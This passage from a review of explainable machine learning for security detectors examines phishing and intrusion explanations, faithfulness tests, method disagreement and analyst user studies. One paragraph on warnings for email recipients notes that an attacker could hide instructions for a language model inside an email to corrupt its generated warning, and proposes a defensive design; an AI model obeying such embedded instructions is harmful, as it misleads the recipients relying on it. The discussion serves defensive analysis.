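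Another detector in Zhang and colleagues' review combines a page's address, text and images, and uses attention weights to show which mattered most. Even if the weights are faithful, an explanation that the image mattered most is much less useful than one that names a brand.

### Warnings for ordinary recipients

A security analyst can look up more evidence, but someone who receives a suspicious email often has to decide alone. Zhang and colleagues list questions that a recipient might ask, such as why the filter marked a message as spam and how the filter differs from an older one. A warning mainly has to explain why the message was flagged, and preferably help the person decide what to do. An attribution of 0.31 for address length does neither, whereas a bank's customer can learn from Phishpedia's reason why the page was flagged, then close it and type in the bank's address.

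Persuasion cues are another kind of reason that people can recognise. Zhang and colleagues describe phishing-email detectors that look for promises of gain and threats of loss. These detectors had F1 scores 5% to 20% higher than that of a model without the cues. The parcel message quoted earlier, which demanded a fee "today to avoid return", contains a threat of loss. A warning could point this out, but genuine payment reminders use the same kind of pressure, so the cue alone is weak evidence.

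A language model could write a warning for each message. But it could misstate the detector's reasons, as happened with ExAI5G, and a recipient is even less likely than an expert to notice. The attacker could also hide instructions for the language model in the email. A safer design would give the model only facts that other software has checked, such as the recognised brand and the real address, and limit it to phrasing them.

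User studies of phishing warnings that give a reason need to measure how people respond to both phishing and genuine messages. Suppose adding a reason raises the share of people who obey a warning from 60% to 80%. If 900 of 1,000 warnings are correct, 180 more people avoid a phishing message and 20 more ignore a genuine one. If only 100 are correct, the numbers are reversed. Asking people whether the explanation convinced them would not distinguish these cases, because a convincing reason also leads more people to obey false warnings.

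### What counts as spam or a botnet

The amount of research on these detectors depends heavily on how a reviewer defines the categories. Zhang and colleagues list three studies under spam, but only one, on text messages, deals with spam in the usual sense. The other two concern fake news and hate speech. Their six botnet studies include one on social media accounts that retweet automatically, but they put three studies of generated domain names in a separate category.

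| Definition | Studies in the review |
|---|---|
| Spam, as Zhang and colleagues define it | 3 |
| Unwanted messages only | 1 |
| Unwanted messages, including phishing emails | 2 |
| Botnets, as Zhang and colleagues define them | 6 |
| Networks of infected machines only | 5 |
| Networks of infected machines, plus the separate domain-name studies | 8 |

The choice also affects how difficult the task appears. In the fake-news study, only 2.2% of the models had an AUC above 0.85, whereas six of the seven text-message filters had an accuracy above 96%. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but a reader who took both studies as evidence about spam might conclude that spam filtering is unreliable. The hate-speech study found that models which classify well do not always give plausible or faithful explanations. This is a useful warning for anyone explaining text classifiers, but the study did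 not test a spam filter.

The word "bot" causes the same confusion. *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) uses SHAP and LIME to explain a model that identifies automated Twitter accounts, partly by their follower ratio. A search for "bot detection" and "SHAP" would return it alongside BotStop. But an automated account can run on an uninfected computer, and its follower ratio doesn't help an analyst find an infected one. A review that groups the two should at least report separate counts, so that readers can see how few studies address the detector that interests them.

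## Whether explanations are faithful to the detector

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the detector computed, and plausible if it fits what people know about the attack. A person can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but testing faithfulness requires running the detector.

| Feature named | Detector relies on the connection rate | Detector relies on the laboratory machine's address |
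|---|---|---|
| Connection rate | Faithful and plausible | Plausible only |
| Address | Neither | Faithful only |

If the detector relies on the address, an explanation that names the address exposes a flaw in the training data. A reviewer who checked only plausibility would reject that explanation and accept one that named the connection rate.

Some studies measure plausibility under another name. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) compares LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on a neural network that sorts alerts into important and irrelevant ones. The security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology collected the alerts over 60 days. DeepLIFT did best overall on four criteria. One of these, called reliability, measures how well an explanation matches five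 features that the centre's analysts consider essential. If the network ignored one of the five, a faithful explanation would leave it out and get a lower score.

Expert interviews can have the same problem. Bhusal and colleagues showed a malware specialist the top features that eight explanation methods had found for a PDF detector. The specialist would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first. This selects methods by how well they match the specialist's expectations of malware, regardless of what the network has learned.

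### Measuring faithfulness

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for explanations in security. Descriptive accuracy is the one that tests faithfulness. It measures the detector's score for its original verdict after the *k* top-ranked features have gone:

DAₖ(*x*) = *f*(*x* with its *k* top-ranked features set to zero).

A better ranking makes the score fall faster as *k* grows. In the port-scan example, with removed features set to baseline values instead of zeros, removing the connection rate lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.25, while removing the unanswered share lowers it only to 0.35. An explanation that ranks the connection rate first therefore does better.

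The test can mislead when several features carry the same evidence, because removing the top-ranked feature may not change the detector's output even if the ranking is right. The result also depends on what replaces the removed features, just as any attribution depends on its baseline.

The other five criteria concern whether an explanation is usable.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features have a relevance close to zero |
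| Completeness | Whether the method gives a meaningful explanation for every possible input |
| Stability | The overlap between the top features from repeated runs on the same input |
| Efficiency | The time each explanation takes |
| Robustness | Whether an attacker could separate the explanation from the prediction |

To measure sparsity, the researchers scale the relevance values to between −1 and 1 and calculate the share that lies between −*r* and *r* for every *r* from 0 to 1. They then take the area under the resulting curve. A method that returned the same three features for every input would do well on all five criteria without explaining anything.

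Other studies replace features and use a correlation, instead of descriptive accuracy, to check whether those with larger attributions cause larger falls in the score. Bhusal and colleagues also describe a test called monotonicity, which adds features back in order of importance and checks whether the model's performance keeps improving.

### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues applied their criteria to neural networks based on four systems published in 2017 and 2018.

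| System | Task | Examples | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Detect Android malware from named features | 129,013 apps | 0.925 |
| Mimicus+ | Detect malicious PDFs from 135 features | 10,000 files | 0.994 |
| DAMD | Detect Android malware from raw instructions | 2,123 apps | 0.953 |
| VulDeePecker | Find security flaws in C and C++ source code | 39,757 snippets | 0.819 |

They compared three methods that use a network's internals (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP) with three that only query it (LIME, Kernel SHAP and LEMNA). The results below are averages over the four systems. Descriptive accuracy is the area under the curve of falling scores, so lower is better. For sparsity and stability, higher is better.

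| Method | Descriptive accuracy | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 176 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

The time for LRP is the average of its four published times. The study's own summary gives 0.05 seconds, which is their sum.

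Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP for security systems, and LIME when the network's internals are unavailable. The evidence for Integrated Gradients and LRP is strongest on DAMD, where they scored about 0.50 on descriptive accuracy (lower is better) and no other method scored below 0.86. But Warnecke and colleagues overstate the result by ranking the methods that use internals above the others on every criterion. LIME did slightly better than plain gradients on average, and it matched Integrated Gradients on VulDeePecker, with 0.571 against 0.574.

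The three methods with perfect stability scores involve no random sampling, so those scores are not evidence of faithfulness. The low scores partly reflect the settings. LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies of each input, while some DAMD apps had more than 500,000 features. A regression on 500 samples cannot reliably estimate that many coefficients, and LIME's top features on DAMD overlapped by only 0.04 between runs. SHAP's poor results apply to Kernel SHAP on neural networks, not to Tree SHAP.

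LEMNA did poorly in Warnecke and colleagues' tests, even though its developers designed it for security. Its explanations were the least sparse, and LIME beat it on descriptive accuracy in all four systems. For one malicious app in DAMD, LRP gave 14 instructions a relevance above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048. LEMNA took about an hour to explain the largest app. LEMNA's developers had found the opposite on PDF malware, where LIME did no better than chance. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA with three linear models instead of six, which may explain part of the difference.

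Completeness was a problem for all the query-based methods, because they need some altered copies to get the opposite verdict. Deleting features often makes a malicious app look benign, but seldom makes a benign app look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues found that it could be enough for 5% of the copies to switch. In Drebin+, 97% of malicious apps reached that level, but only a quarter to a third of benign ones did (the study's figures vary). For one benign app, SHAP returned zero for every feature.

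Warnecke and colleagues count such an explanation as a failure, but it may be correct given what SHAP measures. SHAP takes the difference between an app's score and a baseline score and divides it among the features. If an app with no features also looks benign, and no deletion changes the score, there is no difference to divide. An analyst who wants to know what separates the app from malware needs a malicious baseline.

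The researchers also applied LRP without access to the detector's internals, by training surrogate networks on the detector's predictions and explaining the surrogates. For Drebin+, the surrogates' top ten features overlapped by about 0.7 with the original network's, but by about 0.85 with each other's. Judging the surrogates by their agreement with each other would therefore overestimate how well they matched the detector. For PDFs, the overlap with the original was only about 0.55.

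### Spurious features in the four systems

Warnecke and colleagues report that all four networks relied on features unrelated to security, but their detailed account supports this for only three:

- The PDF detector gave weight to the number of trailer sections and of boxes in US letter size.
- Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, a home-screen launcher entry and the internet permission as signs of a benign app, although all three are also common in malware.
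- VulDeePecker responded to many semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that it had memorised details of its training data.

The account of DAMD mentions no such feature. The instructions highlighted for DAMD came from malicious functions, such as the code the GoldDream family uses to intercept texts and calls.

Some of the apparent flaws may come from comparing each input with an empty one. The average position of pages was among the five most important features for malicious PDFs. But the detector records only whether a feature is present, and this one was present in 100% of both malicious and benign files, so it cannot help separate the two classes. The study did not retrain the networks without the suspicious features, which would have shown how much the networks' accuracy depended on those features.

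JavaScript appeared in 88% of malicious PDFs and about 6% of benign ones, and it dominated the explanations. Because JavaScript is a genuine warning sign, the explanations were plausible as well as faithful, but they also revealed a weakness in the detector, which depended heavily on this one indicator.

### How explanation methods create impossible flows

LIME and SHAP query the detector with altered inputs, many of which could not come from a real network. El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe four kinds of rule that such inputs can break.

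| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | A flow cannot have a negative duration |
| Order | The largest packet is at least as long as the average one |
| Protocol | A UDP flow has no TCP flags |
| Derived value | The range of packet lengths equals the maximum minus the minimum |

LIME breaks these rules when it alters features separately. SHAP breaks them when it combines features from two flows, such as the protocol of one and the flags of the other. A faithfulness test can also break them when it replaces a feature with its average.

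Suppose one detector ignores both the protocol and the TCP reset flag, and a second is identical except that it adds 0.6 to the score of any UDP flow with that flag. UDP flows never have the flag, so the two detectors behave identically on real traffic. If LIME queries all four combinations of protocol and flag equally often, its coefficient for the flag is 0 for the first detector and 0.3 for the second. An analyst would conclude that the second detector uses the reset flag, although it does so only for flows that never occur.

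El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every query obeys the rules. Let *V* be the set of valid flows. If two detectors *f* and *g* give the same replies to every query within *V*, and the method explaining *f* never leaves *V*, then

*E*(*f*, *x*, ω) = *E*(*g*, *x*, ω),

where *E* is the explanation of input *x* and ω stands for the random numbers the method uses. The proof follows the queries one by one. Both runs start with the same query and get the same reply, so they choose the same next query, and so on to the end. If the method sometimes leaves *V*, the probability that the two explanations differ is at most the probability that a run includes an invalid query.

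The "replies" include everything the method obtains from the detector, which for Integrated Gradients means gradients as well as scores. For example, *f*(*u*, *v*) = 0 and *g*(*u*, *v*) = *v* have equal scores wherever *v* = 0, but their gradients with respect to *v* are 0 and 1. Two detectors can therefore have equal scores on all valid flows and still give different replies to a method that uses gradients.

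The theorem rules out one source of misleading explanations but does not establish faithfulness, because a method that returned the same list for every detector would also satisfy it. A flow can also obey every declared rule and still never occur in practice.

### The protocol-aware audit

In the same study, El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested rule-aware versions of four methods. They used four intrusion datasets and three models (a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees), which gave 12 comparisons for LIME. The table shows how much LIME's top features overlapped between repeated runs, where 1 means identical sets.

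| Datasets | Comparisons | Standard LIME | Rule-respecting LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.575 |
| NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017 | 6 | 0.313 | 0.583 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the first row, where standard LIME repeated its top features perfectly and rule-respecting LIME did not. In the second row, rule-respecting LIME was the more repeatable of the two. Its repeatability was about the same on both pairs of datasets, while standard LIME's went from one extreme to the other.

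LIME samples at random, so a perfect score is surprising, especially with three different kinds of model. A fixed random seed could produce it, as could a degenerate explanation that is the same every time. The study does not report its seeds, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that standard LIME was reliable on those datasets.

The two versions also differed in faithfulness, which the study measured by replacing top-ranked features with their average values and correlating the fall in score with the attributions. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, four times from positive to negative. LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07 for the neural network but rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for the random forest.

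These figures do not show that obeying the rules makes LIME less faithful to neural networks. The test replaces features with averages, which can itself create impossible flows, so an explanation may score well for describing how the detector treats those flows. A fairer test would repair the altered flows before scoring them.

The audit cannot isolate the effect of the rules either. Rule-respecting LIME draws the protocol and other categorical features from training flows, then repairs any broken rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues introduced the new sampling and the repair together, so either could have caused the differences. Testing each change alone would separate their effects.

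SHAP did much better here than in the older comparison. With the standard settings, it had the highest average faithfulness on the neural network, at 0.63, followed by Integrated Gradients at 0.57 and DeepLIFT at 0.51. The detectors, SHAP software and faithfulness test all differed from those of Warnecke and colleagues, so neither study supports a general ranking of the methods. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, a 2026 study outside security, also found that SHAP's faithfulness varied between datasets, with a violation rate of 6% on housing data and 26% on wine data in one faithfulness test.

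### When methods disagree

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings for one neural network trained on NSL-KDD and found a correlation of −0.137. Features that ranked high in one method tended, if anything, to rank slightly lower in the other.

In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) found similar disagreement among explanations of Android malware detectors. They trained random forests on 295 features and compared LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that give local if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. The average overlap between the five methods' top features was below 0.3 on every dataset. For one app, LIME gave the permission to read text messages a value of 0.011 in favour of malware, while SHAP gave it −0.085.

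Opposite signs do not necessarily mean that either method is wrong. Suppose a linear detector gives the permission a weight of 0.8, the app does not request it, and 10% of the background apps do. A LIME coefficient for having the permission is 0.8. The SHAP value is 0.8 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.08, because lacking the permission makes this app look slightly safer than average. Fan and colleagues' example does not show whether the app requested the permission, so it is unclear whether this explains the opposite signs.

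Disagreement between two explanations shows an error when both estimate the same quantity. If two runs of Kernel SHAP with the same baseline give different top features, at least one estimate is inaccurate, and more samples should bring them together. If LIME and SHAP differ because they use different neighbourhoods or baselines, more samples will not remove the difference, and the analyst has to decide which comparison matters for the alert.

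In other cases, rerunning the detector can show whether an explanation is faithful. Bhusal and colleagues explained an alert from DeepLog, the log anomaly detector, about a sequence of ten events. Plain gradients and DeepLIFT gave the highest relevance to the first event, the routine receipt of a data block, while Integrated Gradients and LIME favoured an event that recorded a process ending. A log specialist thought the first event should not have ranked highly, but that opinion concerns plausibility. To find out which events DeepLog used, someone would have to replace each one in turn and see how the prediction changed.

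Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness if they share assumptions. In the protocol-aware audit, the rule-respecting versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had rank correlations with each other above 0.91 on three datasets. Both were applied to the same network with the same baseline, so an unsuitable baseline would have distorted both sets of results.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports much closer agreement. LIME and SHAP shared their top three features in 91.4% of 500 access-control decisions. But the paper also says its SHAP software was incompatible with the model LIME explained, so it is unclear what the researchers compared.

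### Sanity checks

A sanity check looks for signs that an explanation ignores the model. Fan and colleagues give the example of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture. Its output can look like a convincing explanation of an image classifier, but it would be the same for any classifier. One check is to replace a trained network's parameters with random numbers. If the explanations barely change, they cannot depend on what the network learned. Earlier research found that some widely used methods fail this check. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can depend on the parameters and still misrepresent them.

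Fan and colleagues designed their own checks on explanations for Android malware detection. They trained four nearly identical forests, with 98 to 101 trees, and measured how similar each method's explanations were across them. They also measured whether apps from the same malware family got more similar explanations than apps from different families. The family scores below are for one dataset with 36 families.

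| Method | Similarity across forests | Same-family minus different-family similarity | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | About 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.5–1.6 |
| SHAP | About 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.1–4.5 |
| Anchor | Below 0.6 | 0.27 | 52–156 |
| LORE | Below 0.6 | 0.15 | 71–216 |
| LEMNA | Below 0.4 | 0.14 | 2.1–2.6 |

LIME and SHAP were far more stable in Fan and colleagues' tests than in Warnecke and colleagues' tests, where LIME scored 0.48 and SHAP 0.26 on Drebin+. The studies' different definitions of stability make this gap harder to explain. Unless Fan and colleagues fixed the random seed, their measure includes variation between runs as well as differences between forests, which should make the explanations look less stable. The number of altered copies and the type of detector are more likely reasons for the gap.

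The family score partly measures plausibility, since it assumes that a detector recognises related apps by the same features. If a forest recognised one app in a family by its permissions and another by its system calls, faithful explanations for the two apps would differ and the score would fall.

The most direct test changed each method's top features and counted how often the verdict flipped. LIME did best, and changing enough of its top features flipped nearly every verdict. SHAP's lower score may be partly due to the test. In the example above, three of SHAP's top five features had negative values, which means they counted against the malware verdict, so changing them should strengthen that verdict rather than reverse it. A better test would change only the features that support the verdict.

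Both studies favour LIME among the methods that only query the detector, and both found serious problems with LEMNA. But Fan and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients or LRP, and their results do not establish the ground truth for individual apps. They acknowledge that even expert analysts cannot identify every malicious behaviour in a sample.

### Manipulation and misuse

Someone with enough access to a system may be able to make its explanations misleading. Warnecke and colleagues rated all six methods they examined as vulnerable to this, based on published research rather than their own experiments. However, they noted that the known attacks needed access to parts of the system, and that many would need further work to apply to programs, where a careless change can stop the code from running.

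In their protocol-aware audit, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared attributions before and after flows were altered to mislead the detector. The most stable method, rule-respecting DeepLIFT, had an average similarity of 0.45, where 1 means the attributions point in the same direction. A low value is not necessarily a fault, because a faithful explanation should change when the verdict does. They did not test attacks aimed at the explanations themselves.

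Bhusal and colleagues warn that accurate explanations can help an adversary reconstruct a model or parts of its training data. The earlier advice to restrict access to counterfactuals therefore applies to other explanations too. If the only explanations of a detector come from its supplier, a buyer should be cautious and test the detector independently on traffic or files that the supplier has not seen.

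## Whether explanations help analysts and developers

A faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Studies of usefulness measure trust, reliance or decisions, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, and it is appropriate when people follow the detector's correct verdicts and overrule its wrong ones, so researchers need to know which verdicts were wrong to measure appropriate reliance. They also have to compare accuracy or speed with and without an explanation to show that it improves decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews such measures across research on AI-assisted human decisions.

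Suppose analysts judge 100 alerts, of which 80 are real and 20 false, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Real alerts confirmed | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| False alerts confirmed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

With explanations, analysts' trust rises and they confirm 94 of 100 alerts instead of 78, but they make no more correct decisions because they have only become readier to accept any alert. If 20 of the 100 alerts were real and 80 false, the same change in behaviour would cut correct decisions from about 66 to about 36. Tests of explanations therefore need a realistic share of false alerts.

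*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial in which 167 security analysts sorted a queue of 25 emails. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts with a brief rationale, and learned beforehand that its "malicious" verdicts were 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts 95% correct. Comparing this group with a control group separately for each type of email can show whether the agent's mistakes mislead analysts. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the rationale, because the same group also received the verdicts and the accuracy figures.

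In normal use, the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts never see them. At 95% accuracy, five of every 100 closed emails would be malicious, and no explanation could help an analyst catch them.

### How many studies involve users

As cited earlier, Nadeem and colleagues report that 58% of studies support users and 14% test explanations with people. They also report that 22.3% support model designers. They selected 75 studies from more than 300 papers, but no whole number of studies out of 75 rounds to any of these percentages. Their summary table lists 49 of the 75 (65%) under support for users. Some studies have more than one objective, so the percentages may be shares of all classifications rather than of all studies.

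The review describes the 14% as a share of "cases" in one place and of "the reviewed literature" in another. 14% of the 49 user-support studies would be seven studies, and 14% of all 75 would be ten or eleven. Either way, few studies tested their explanations on people, and those that did had a median of eight participants. The 22.3% includes both studies that check explanation methods and studies that check detectors, so the share that helps developers debug a detector is smaller.

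Nadeem and colleagues also found 17 studies that did not specify who the explanations were for, and six that treated the user and the designer as the same person. A developer's favourable opinion of an explanation is poor evidence that an analyst could use it.

### Debugging a botnet detector

To show how developers can use explanations, Nadeem and colleagues worked through an example with CTU-13, a public dataset of network flows from infected virtual machines and ordinary computers. They trained gradient-boosted trees and, for comparison, a decision tree with nine nodes. They then explained the boosted model's predictions for 140 flows, 40 of which it had misclassified.

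SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on each flow's destination port, source port and start time. The start time is useless on future traffic. When the researchers moved one flow's start time back four weeks, the model's classification changed from malicious (65% probability) to benign (94% probability). The operating system usually assigns the source port arbitrarily, but the infected machines had used only a small range of source ports. The researchers removed the start time and source port and retrained the models. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of malicious flows and the percentage of benign flows that a model labels correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

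| Model | All features | Without start time and source port |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 86.4% | 74.4% |
| Decision tree, nine nodes | 83.6% | 58.1% |

Nadeem and colleagues call the lower scores an improvement. These scores are a better guide to how the models would perform elsewhere, but only a test on another network could show that the new models catch more bots. The table also weakens the case for the small tree, which was almost as accurate as the boosted model when both could use the shortcuts but 16 points worse without them. A somewhat larger tree might have closed part of that gap.

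The explanations were less reliable as a guide to individual errors. One malicious flow that the model missed used port 3389, which belongs to Windows remote desktop, a common target for attackers. SHAP gave the port by far the largest value, and it counted towards the benign verdict because mostly benign computers used remote desktop in CTU-13. The researchers discovered this by examining the training data. An analyst who saw only the size of the value would probably assume that the port had counted towards an attack.

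Their account of a false alarm is less convincing. They attribute it to the connection state and the number of bytes sent, because both feature values appeared almost exclusively in malicious training flows. But the features' SHAP values have opposite signs, 0.234 and −0.176, so only one of them can have pushed the model towards its mistake.

LIME gave the connection state almost no weight for the same flow. Across the 140 flows, the two methods' top three features had a disagreement rate of 25.5%. LIME also gave low weights to nearly all features in nearly all flows, which Nadeem and colleagues interpret as low confidence. A low weight can also mean that the score barely changes near that flow, or that a straight line fits the model badly, so a developer should check the fit before drawing a conclusion.

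The tutorial suggests judging an explanation by whether its reader can predict how the model will classify a new flow. This is easy with a nine-node tree but difficult with SHAP values, which do not show how the model's output would change if the input were slightly different. The test would suit a user study well, but the tutorial had no participants.

### What practitioners expect

*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews of about an hour with 18 security practitioners, recruited between November 2021 and September 2022. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts. The researchers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help.

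| Explanation | Had met it in a tool | Thought it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Features that mattered most | 3 | 15 |
| Confidence of the prediction | 7 | 14 |
| Similar past examples | 3 | 16 |
| Relevant history of the file or address | 4 | 16 |

Most of the favourable opinions were therefore about interview examples rather than tools the participants had used. Some of the experience in the first column may also have come from rule-based tools. The study is good evidence of what practitioners hope for, but not of how well deployed explanations work.

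Ten participants wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was right, and nine so they could understand the attack. Highlighted features could serve both purposes. A confidence score such as "90% malicious" helps only with the first, because it doesn't show what the attacker did. One manager proposed investigating by hand whenever confidence fell below 70%, while a researcher said a figure such as 72% makes security staff nervous.

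Participants wanted to know who was attacking, whether the attack was part of a pattern and which addresses or ports to block. Feature attribution does not provide any of this information. One manager thought that suggested actions could conflict with his organisation's approved response plans. Some participants worried that explanations would give them more to read without saving time, because analysts investigate alerts before acting anyway. Others worried that a wrong explanation would lead someone to dismiss a real attack.

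Most participants were more concerned about whether the tools classified correctly than about a lack of explanation, which was not the main obstacle to adoption. They complained particularly about false alarms. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) similarly cites evidence that alarm quality affects analysts' actions and workload. Participants did not always find rules easier to understand than learned models. One manager said that staff faced with an unclear signature usually went to find the person who wrote it.

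### Experiments with alerts

*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that selects relevant information about intrusion alerts and explains it. Thirteen participants each classified 12 alerts, four in each of three conditions. They received the assistant's help once in the "one-time" condition and could work through additional information with it in the "iterative" condition.

| Who classified the alerts | Accuracy | Average time per alert |
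|---|---|---|
| ContextBuddy alone | 75.0% | – |
| Participants alone | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Participants with one-time help | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| Participants with iterative help | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

With one-time help, people did better than either they or the assistant did alone, so they must have overruled some of its errors. Explanations are supposed to produce this combination of appropriate reliance and better decisions. With iterative help, the benefit disappeared entirely. The average scores for explanations were similar in the three conditions (4.06, 4.19 and 4.12) and did not reflect this difference in performance.

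Each accuracy figure for participants is based on 52 decisions, and one-time and iterative help differed by 11 decisions. Only one participant had used an intrusion detection system before, so experienced analysts might respond differently. The experiment tested the explanations and the selection of information together, so either could account for the gain. Sessions lasted at most two hours, and the iterative version might have done better with more practice. Nadeem and colleagues cite a simple explanation tool that took analysts a full day to get used to.

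*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) involved more experienced people: 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. They sorted simulated alerts into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives, and two senior analysts had checked the correct answers in advance. Each participant used four styles of explanation in varying order, with four alerts per style. The researchers measured accuracy, time, mental workload and trust, so they could check whether the styles people trusted also helped them decide.

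Because all 16 alerts came with an explanation, the study can compare the styles with each other but not with having no explanation. It is also too small to detect modest differences between styles. Each style accounts for 96 decisions, and if accuracy is around 80%, two equally good styles could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance.

### A trust survey and a figure without a source

Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, asked 15 cybersecurity specialists in Bangladesh about an intrusion detector trained on NSL-KDD and explained with SHAP. The specialists worked through a case study and then rated trust, reliability and usability on five-point scales. The study did not test a version without explanations, so the ratings are not evidence that SHAP increased trust. It also did not record whether participants followed correct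 verdicts or rejected wrong ones, and the researchers plan to measure reliance in future work.

The reported Cronbach's alpha was 0.90 for trust, 0.90 for reliability and 0.60 for usability. This statistic measures how consistently people answer related questions, so a high value for trust doesn't show that the participants' trust was justified. Some caution about this system was warranted, because its two neural networks caught only 33% and 23% of the attacks in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine. The published SHAP analysis covered only denial-of-service attacks, on which both networks did very well.

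Bouke and colleagues write that rule-based explanations raised analysts' alert-validation rates from 61% to 94%, and attribute this result to a 2021 study in which Mahbooba and colleagues trained a decision tree on connection records. That study contains neither figure, has no participants and does not measure validation rates. It ranks features, extracts rules and compares the tree's accuracy with that of two other models. Mahbooba and colleagues argue that readable rules should help security staff trust a detector, which is reasonable, but they did not test it.

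The figures need support from another source before they can be cited as a result. Even a real rise of that size would be hard to interpret, because if "validation" meant confirming alerts, analysts might have become less critical, like those in the example of 100 alerts.

### Using explanations to adjust a detector

Explanations could also reduce analysts' work by showing which alerts to suppress. *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested this on a random forest trained on UNSW-NB15. SHAP and LIME gave high importance to traffic volume and duration, which suggested that the detector was flagging large but legitimate transfers. The researchers then raised or refined alert thresholds for such traffic and adjusted the rules for handling alerts. They report that the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 6%.

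The "analysts" in this study were predefined rules that simulated expert decisions, so the study provides no evidence about human understanding. The results also don't establish that the explanations reduced false alarms. The study was designed to compare the detector alone, the detector with explanations, and the detector with changes based on them, but it reports only one overall outcome. Raising a threshold also reduces false alarms, so a team that tuned it on validation data without SHAP or LIME might have achieved the same result.

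The researchers also did not measure recall, the share of attacks caught, before and after the change. On the earlier example network, with a million flows a day, cutting the false-positive rate from 18% to 6% would remove about 120,000 false alerts a day. That would be a large benefit if the detector still caught the same attacks, but a threshold high enough to block every alert would remove even more false alerts while missing every attack.

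The starting false-positive rate of 18% is also doubtful. The forest's published accuracy, precision and recall were 95.3%, 94.8% and 96.1%, which together imply a false-positive rate of about 5.5%, close to the rate reported after the intervention. The 18% may come from a different threshold or part of the data, but then the paper needs to state which. A developer who wants to try the method should tune one copy of the detector with explanations and another without them, then compare false alarms at the same recall.

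### Explanations written by language models

Language models can supply the context that Mink and colleagues' participants lacked. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the Companion, an AI assistant in a working security operations centre. Two researchers who joined the centre saw analysts repeatedly collect evidence from several systems, then judge it using their knowledge of the organisation. The Companion therefore gathers the evidence and drafts a report, and the analyst makes the decision.

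The researchers first used the tool for their own alerts. Once they were comfortable relying on it to close tickets, they offered it for four months to other analysts whom managers considered experienced enough. These analysts were briefed on its limitations and told to treat its output as support for their own decisions. Because use was voluntary, a simple comparison between users and non-users could reflect differences in skill or workload.

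Such a report may be useful and accurate without explaining the detector. Suppose the port-scan detector raises an alert and the assistant finds a maintenance ticket that authorises the scan. The ticket may be enough to resolve the alert, but it was not one of the detector's two inputs, so it had no effect on the score. It would be plausible but false to report that the detector raised the alert because it found no ticket.

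The same can happen when a language model receives the correct attributions, as the ExAI5G texts showed. A developer can test for this by giving the model altered attributions. If its account barely changes, it is relying on general knowledge of attacks rather than the detector's reasons. When a language model produces the verdict itself, its stated reason is also generated text, so the developer can remove the evidence it cites and see whether the verdict changes.

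An analyst with a draft report can check some kinds of statement much more easily than others. These examples are invented.

| Statement in the report | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "The computer contacted 400 addresses in five minutes." | Open the flow records |
| "The scan was authorised." | Open the ticket and compare the machine and the time |
| "The connection rate caused the alert." | Return the rate to baseline and rerun the detector |
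| "The attacker is preparing to steal data." | Look for further evidence, as the alert alone cannot establish intent |

Each factual sentence should therefore link to the record it came from. Statements about the detector need a stored attribution and the detector's version, and preferably a button that reruns the detector with the named feature changed. Most analysts could not carry out the third check otherwise.

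Links help only if people open them. Research outside security, cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that "cognitive forcing", such as asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's, can reduce overreliance on AI. This would slow down work on routine alerts, so a security team might reserve it for alerts with serious consequences. The team could also test whether analysts check the drafts by placing known errors in reports on old alerts and counting how many the analysts catch.

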